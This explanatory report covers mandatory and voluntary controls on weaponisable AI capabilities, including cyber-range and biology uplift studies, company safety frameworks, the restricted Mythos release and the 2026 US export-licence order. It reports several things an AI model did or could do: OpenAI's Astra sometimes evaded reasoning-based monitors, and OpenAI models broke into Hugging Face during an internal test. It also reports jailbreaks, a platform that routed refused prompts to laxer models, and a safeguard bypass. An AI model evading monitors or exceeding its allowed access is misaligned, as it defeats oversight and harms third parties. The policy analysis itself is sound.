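# Mandatory Government Controls on AI Capabilities That Could Be Used as Weapons

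## What makes an AI capability usable as a weapon, and what can be controlled

Mandatory government controls on weaponisable AI capabilities require AI companies to keep their models from helping people carry out serious attacks. They apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments worry about two kinds of harm, cyberattacks and attacks with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. In the first years of chatbots, most of the protection against both came from companies' voluntary promises. By the end of 2026, governments in the United States, Europe and China had added laws, orders and tests whose legal force varied widely.

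A weaponisable capability is an ability of an AI model that would materially help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. "Materially" is hard to define. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measures the help against what a person could already achieve with search engines, published literature and online forums, in scenarios with at least 100 casualties. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses an absolute standard for the "Critical" level of its cyber scale. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and execute a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

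When a model's risk is measured relative to public tools, the measured risk falls as those tools improve. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection tested whether its new model helped a novice more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. A dangerous model can pass this kind of test if an equally dangerous one is already available.

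### Dual use

Most AI capabilities that could be used as weapons also have beneficial uses, so they are called "dual use". Finding a flaw in software, for example, involves the same search whether the aim is to repair it or to break in through it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. AISI reports that one of them, for under £150, found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. The institute's engineers thought that a routine review would probably have missed it.

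Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a researcher who used its models to plan work on the genetic traits that let bird flu spread among mammals. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* explains that such work can help scientists recognise a natural strain that might cause a pandemic, but can also help someone create one. A rule that removed the capability would also take it from vaccine developers and security teams, so most controls are meant to govern who can use it and under what conditions.

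### What current models can do

For cyberattacks, the clearest evidence is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes the hardest test the institute had yet built. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack safely. It imitates a fictional company with valuable research to protect and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no deliberately planted weak path. AISI worked on the range for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had separate corporate, management and research zones and automated protection on its machines. The models started with a network connection and no login details, and their only instruction was to gain administrator control of the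 research zone.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The first model to beat the testing institute's small and weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April.

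Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and one of the built-in Windows defences was off for technical reasons. A router error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break through to. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Help Net Security reports that he nevertheless thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since bigger budgets or a human guide could improve on them. The main open question is how much a competent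 team of live defenders would slow such a model down.

The evidence on biology is less settled. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the uncertainty range (0.74 to 2.62) includes no benefit.

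Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on biosecurity problems as novices with the internet alone. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined transcripts from the laboratory trial, which used mid-2025 models, and found that the models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial's null result is therefore weak evidence that current chatbots can't supply the hands-on skill novices lack.

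### Where a control can act

A government can intervene at several stages of a model's life, starting before it is trained. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and the specialised chips that provide it are physical, expensive and traceable, so a state can license their sale or require large users to register. These controls can hold back a developer who lacks chips, but they do nothing about a model that someone has already trained. The $168 runs on Zero Energy suggest that an attack needs little computing after that point. Size is also a poor guide to danger in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* points out that a fairly small model with the right genetic data can design new viruses that infect bacteria.

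During training, a developer can leave out hazardous material and teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. This works against casual users and many determined ones. Some users try jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but about one in twelve still gets past Astra. Refusal training also leaves the underlying skill in place, and it is hard to see how a developer could remove the skill of finding software flaws without making the model a worse programmer.

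Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer and discard all its other safeguards. Those safeguards therefore depend on weight security, meaning the physical, network and staff measures that stop theft. Weight security does not stop a paying customer from misusing the model.

Pre-release testing shows what a model can do before the public gets it, but it can't prevent a release unless somebody has the duty or the power to act on a bad result. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched the model later that month with its own "Critical" rating, and AISI published its findings in December. Tests can also provide weak evidence. Reflection's trial covered one pathogen, involved no laboratory work and, by the company's account, did not produce statistically significant results.

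Controls have the most force at release. A developer can withhold a model or offer it only to selected organisations, which shuts out everyone else except its own staff. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the model, and users can strip out its safeguards. Rival developers also limit the value of withholding a model. The Decoder reports that the open-weight models tested on 70 AISI cyber tasks matched closed ones from four to five months earlier. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps, but the NCSC expects them to reach Astra's level of cyber skill during 2027. A ban on release in one country would probably delay wider access to such capabilities by months, and by longer only if other countries joined in.

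The developer of a hosted model can still decide who uses it and for what after release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In the bird flu case, Anthropic's filters blocked the researcher from using its more capable models, and the weaker ones gave what the company judged to be limited help. In another case, Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. However, the request had come through an intermediary platform that got around regional restrictions and passed refused prompts on to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities. Jailbreaks also remain a problem. In December 2025 the UK government reported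 that AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though finding a universal jailbreak now took hours instead of minutes.

Incident reporting comes too late to protect the first victim, but it can help others respond, for example by patching the same flaw or banning the same user. Its usefulness depends heavily on who has to report. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* notes that the UK's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. That duty would fall on the organisation under attack, and the developer whose model assisted the attacker may not have to report anything.

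### What makes a control mandatory

A control is mandatory when a law or official order requires a developer to take some measure and the developer faces a penalty or prohibition if it does not. This requires a legal source, a duty definite enough for a court to tell whether the developer met it, someone who checks, and a consequence. Many measures that look compulsory lack one of these. For example, a statute that requires "appropriate" safeguards but gives no agency the right to inspect them leaves the developer to judge its own compliance.

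Company commitments and government demands therefore sit on a scale:

| Form | Source of the obligation | What a breach can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | A law that covers every developer above some threshold | A fine, a ban or a court order |
| Official order to one company | An agency's decision under a power it already holds | Penalties for that company |
| Contract condition | An agreement, often with a government customer | Loss of the contract, or damages |
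| Enforceable public promise | The company's own statement, together with a law against misleading the public | A case for deception |
| Bare promise | The company's word | Bad publicity |

Only legal duties and official orders are fully mandatory controls, since a contract binds only companies that want the business. An order can be much faster than a law, as when the US Commerce Department imposed an export licence requirement on two Anthropic models in June 2026, but it does not apply to competitors.

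Many developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities trigger which protections. Even if no law requires the framework, a false statement about it can be unlawful. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers. But a company can usually escape a promise in its framework by openly changing the policy, and a regulator would struggle to build a case on a sentence as vague as "we take safety seriously".

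### The case for a mandate and the case against

The basic case for mandatory controls is that the developer earns the revenue from a capable model, while the damage from an attack falls on people who had no part in the decision to release it. An AI-enabled attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions left some services still offline a week later. The damage can also cross borders. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in a speech covered by CBS News in *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

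Competition adds to the problem because a company that spends an extra month on testing loses a month to its rivals. Anthropic's refusals were also less effective than they might have been because the intermediary platform could switch to a less strict model. A common rule removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, at least among the companies it covers. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the technology company Datactic, told ITPro that laboratories were unlikely to open themselves to scrutiny voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

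However, regulators know less than the companies do. Even AISI, which specialises in such tests, misjudged the Zero Energy test range. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Access to companies' systems can narrow the gap. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI did this under a voluntary agreement. Opponents of a mandate can fairly ask whether a company would be as forthcoming with an agency that could fine it, but supporters can answer that a legal right of access would not depend on goodwill.

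Rules also become outdated quickly. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less. If a law takes two years to pass, a five-month doubling time means the tasks will have grown more than 25-fold in length. A statute that lists specific tests or thresholds may therefore be out of date when it takes effect. This is a reason to let an agency revise the details, which means trusting it with more discretion.

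The strongest practical objection is that a restriction that keeps a model from attackers also keeps it from defenders, who could use it to find a £150 flaw in their own systems first. Programmes that give vetted organisations early access reduce this problem for banks and large software companies. But the contractor who looks after a small hospital's network may have to wait for an open-weight equivalent, which attackers will get on the same day.

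## Company safety frameworks and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

Voluntary rules on dangerous AI capabilities mostly take the form of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025.

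### From a threshold to a release decision

A safety framework is a set of promises about what a company will do if a model reaches a given capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cyberattacks, "High" and "Critical". A model counts as "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-6.2 Astra was rated "Critical", the higher threshold, at its launch.

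To find out where a model falls, developers give it hacking puzzles, test it on simulated networks and ask security experts to draw out its abilities. They often test before adding safeguards, afterwards, and again close to release, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

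The rating then determines the protections. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release, because someone could steal the weights or the model could attack other systems while running inside the company.

Finally, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it judges for itself what is sufficient. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

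### What the frameworks share and where they differ

All twelve companies in METR's survey promised deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and periodic updates to their policies. They differed more on promises that could delay a product:

| Promise | Companies making it | Companies not making it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Set capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
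| Halt a release if safeguards are not ready | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Halt development if safeguards are not ready | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Test hard enough to reveal a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Similar promises can also rest on different standards. For biological weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so its standard stays fixed. Amazon's cyber threshold counts only help beyond what other public tools provide, and Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Like Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3, both standards loosen as rival models improve.

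The Frontier Model Forum found more agreement on cyberattacks. Most of its members' frameworks use some version of two thresholds: the model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it carries out a whole attack by itself. The forum recommends using several kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and checking whether it is much better than existing tools at the steps that hold attackers back, such as finding unknown flaws or writing complex malware. It suggests using training compute, which is easy to measure, only to choose which models need a closer look.

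For models that cross a threshold, the report describes layers of protection, including refusal training, filters, account monitoring and a staged release that starts with vetted security professionals. It recommends testing these safeguards separately and together, and monitoring them after release because attackers adapt.

The forum acknowledges several gaps. Its members have not settled what counts as "significant" help or how much evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Attackers can get past filters by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. The thresholds also focus on unskilled attackers and barely cover state-backed groups, which could do the most damage. Two companies could follow all of the forum's advice, test the same model and still reach different decisions.

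### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known case of voluntary restraint began in early 2026, when Anthropic saw signs during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Wide internal use began on 24 February.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's security researchers asked the model to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack a system. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit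 by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these tasks. Its skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, so a rule covering only models built for hacking would not have applied to Mythos Preview.

The model also found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

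Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws, it published cryptographic fingerprints that would later let others confirm it had held the information at the time. Anthropic's security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. By Anthropic's count, the first outside organisations with access had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, which makes it unlikely that the original claims were just marketing.

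Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not make Claude Mythos generally available. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that one of the main reasons was the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs.

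Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners that received access to Claude Mythos: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. Participants could use the model only for defensive security work, such as searching their own and open-source code for flaws or testing their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

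*Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 2 June, announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. The expansion partly answered the objection that restricted access favours large technology companies. But Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools, and its programme had reached about 200.

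In the same announcement, Anthropic stated that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for general release. One week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and some biological requests (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the company had finished its safeguards that week or lowered its standard for them. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

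Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. In a footnote to the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. The policy's four capability thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research, but not cyberattacks.

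### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

OpenAI faced a similar decision that summer, but its framework did have a threshold for the relevant capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

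In further tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to build an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. Starting from an ordinary account, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system. Based on these results, OpenAI gave Astra a Critical rating on 1 September, the first for any of its models, and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

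GPT-6 Astra went on general release two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It trained the model to refuse more requests from accounts that looked risky and added a monitor that could stop unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

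OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a weakness in one of those safeguards, the monitors, which rely partly on the model's written reasoning. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there, and when testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the older model in other tests.

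Some of the caution followed an actual attack, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal cyber test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of this only a week later and then paused new model training for two weeks. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, below Critical. According to OpenAI, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but the test ran without them. The failure was therefore in how OpenAI handled the models internally, which a rule that applied only at release would not have covered.

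The frameworks were a poor guide to what the two companies did. Anthropic withheld a model that its framework would have let it release, while OpenAI released Astra, which it had rated "Critical", the highest risk level in its framework. OpenAI's decision may have been reasonable, since Astra refused dangerous requests far more often than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI's framework allowed a "Critical" model to be released to the public once the company itself was satisfied with the safeguards.

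### How well voluntary commitments hold

The first argument for relying on companies is that they can act quickly. Anthropic set up a restricted release programme for Mythos Preview within six weeks of the model's first wide internal use. OpenAI announced new controls on Astra the day after its staff concluded that they could not rule out a Critical rating. No legislature works at that pace, and an agency would have needed access to the models and people able to test them.

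Frameworks have also led to real safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says its policy led it to build filters against requests related to chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025. Some other companies then built similar filters. Anthropic also temporarily withheld its most capable model, Mythos Preview, from general sale, although neither the law nor its own policy required it to. But another chief executive, or the same one under more commercial pressure, could have decided differently.

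Companies can also rewrite the promises they make. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that division and says of the industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

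Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected, particularly in biology, where models passed the quick tests but longer studies gave ambiguous results. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company could not provide some of the strictest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

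That last argument has some merit, but it undermines the case for voluntary commitments in general. A promise to stop is most useful when competitors are racing ahead, but Anthropic no longer makes that promise unconditionally in those circumstances. The company still promises to delay a model that can automate much of AI research if Anthropic has a clear lead over its rivals, and it says it remains free to pause in other cases.

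Critics objected mainly to the loss of a firm commitment. One participant in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi wrote that the new version replaces hard barriers to release with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He still preferred changing the policy openly to quietly breaking the old promise.

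The new policy is stronger on disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and commission a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its procedures. However, the policy automatically requires outside review of a risk report only when the report both covers a model that can automate AI research to a defined degree and omits important information. A model that was dangerous only because of its hacking or weapons skills would not trigger that review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could request one.

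Smaller changes to a safety framework can matter too. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard for more dangerous models no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it first put the standard into effect that same month.

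Anthropic keeps a public log of these changes, which also records commitments it missed (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it completed a set of evaluations three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and said the delay had improved the tests. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. A regulated company that missed a deadline could not normally give itself twice as long between evaluations, although Anthropic's explanation is plausible and the lapses were small.

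A more serious dispute is whether Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview's risks too late. The policy in force at the time required Anthropic to publish a discussion of a significantly more capable model's risks when it deployed that model publicly. Anthropic did so on 7 April, but some launch partners had by then been using the model for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was probably a breach, since the later release to about 40 organisations apparently counted as public. The argument depends on the meaning of "publicly", which the policy did not define. A separate 30-day deadline for models used internally began only when Anthropic determined that the model posed enough additional risk, which made the deadline hard to miss. The July 2026 version of the policy keeps this rule.

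Outsiders have even less information with which to check a capability rating. Anthropic acknowledges that its assessments increasingly depend on subjective judgement, because Mythos Preview scored too highly on many of the older tests for them to be useful. Late in the evaluation, Anthropic also found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model. Government bodies and other external testers examined Mythos Preview before the announcement, but Anthropic chose to give them access and decided what to do with their findings.

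California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic addresses these requirements in a separate compliance document and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the policy's more ambitious goals are not legally binding.

These promises do not bind companies that never made them. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months and could release them without safeguards. Restricting Mythos Preview could give defenders time to fix their software before then, but it could not stop other developers from releasing their models. In its policy, Anthropic concludes that outside bodies should probably govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether each one's case for safety is good enough.

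## The US export licence order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market three days after their release. It used export control law, which is mainly meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign rivals. No administration had previously applied that law to the use of an AI model. The control was fully mandatory, since it rested on named legal powers and a breach would have brought financial and civil penalties. But it applied to only one company, came with little explanation and ended after 18 days without a court ruling on its legality.

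### How export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export control system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its list of controlled items includes goods, software and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A company that wants to send a controlled item to a restricted destination needs a licence from BIS for that export.

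An export can also happen inside the United States. If an engineer in California gives controlled designs to a French colleague who is not a US permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". The rule matters to AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign nationals.

Most licence requirements appear in published rules, but BIS can also tell a single company, in a private "is-informed letter", that it now needs a licence for a named item. The letter takes effect at once, with no public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They usually concern particular customers, and a public rule often follows.

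### The AI Diffusion Rule

The first US export control on AI models was a published rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before it left office. Alongside new limits on chips, the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes several exceptions. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if they were above the computing threshold. The control would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also export weights without an individual licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. Anyone storing the weights of the most advanced US models abroad had to meet strict security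 conditions. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also required cloud companies, in some cases, to ask whether a customer training a model on their machines planned to export it.

These provisions were meant to stop a foreign rival from getting a copy of a model, but they did not restrict what a foreign customer could ask a model that stayed on its developer's servers.

In practice, companies never had to comply with the rule. Its main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, calling the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Several lawyers writing in June 2026 described the rule as already rescinded, but GAO, Congress's audit office, had found a month earlier in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was still legally in effect because Commerce had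 not taken the steps needed to repeal it. Commerce removed it on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on foreign access to chips in data centres, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports.

In June 2026, the United States had a control on model weights that it declined to enforce, and no published export control on the use of hosted models.

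### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Mythos 5 was a different model from April's Mythos Preview.

The US government had examined Fable 5 before its launch. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that US officials, the UK's AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and that none found a universal jailbreak (a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities). iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told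 Reuters the government had approved the release.

Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on, it needed a licence to send either model outside the United States or to provide it to any foreign person inside the country, including its own employees. "Foreign person" covered everyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. According to a law-firm overview on Mondaq (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

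Lutnick's letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. But the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The text of Lutnick's letter became public on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it.

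Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees in a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 still required a licence, although it was the version with the stronger safeguards. One likely reason is that the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could open an account and use Fable 5.

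Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. He could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

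### The dispute over the trigger

Anthropic and the government agree that the order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic reacted.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, saying that the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). An administration official told Axios that the government had first asked for a pause, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

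Another reason Lutnick gave in his letter was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Press reports suggested that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

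According to Anthropic, the letter contained no specific details, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company initially said that the bypass had revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published the day Commerce lifted the controls, reports that in further tests several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

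These results are strong evidence that Amazon's examples did not depend on Fable 5's special abilities. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the tests can't show how much further a skilled attacker might have got by developing the bypass. Commerce officials have not publicly given comparable detail.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the decision before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a committee member asked whether BIS had done this analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

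Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two could be consistent if officials thought that even very strong safeguards were too weak for a model this capable, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is the case without seeing the assessment.

More evidence might not settle the argument, because the two sides were partly applying different tests. Like a company, a government can judge a model relative to existing tools or against an absolute standard. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a good defence under a relative standard but nearly irrelevant under an absolute one. Hoefer argues that a relative standard avoids pointless restrictions but requires officials to know what every rival model can do. An absolute standard lets a government act before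 a capability spreads, while a restriction is still useful, but almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive.

### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows Commerce to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

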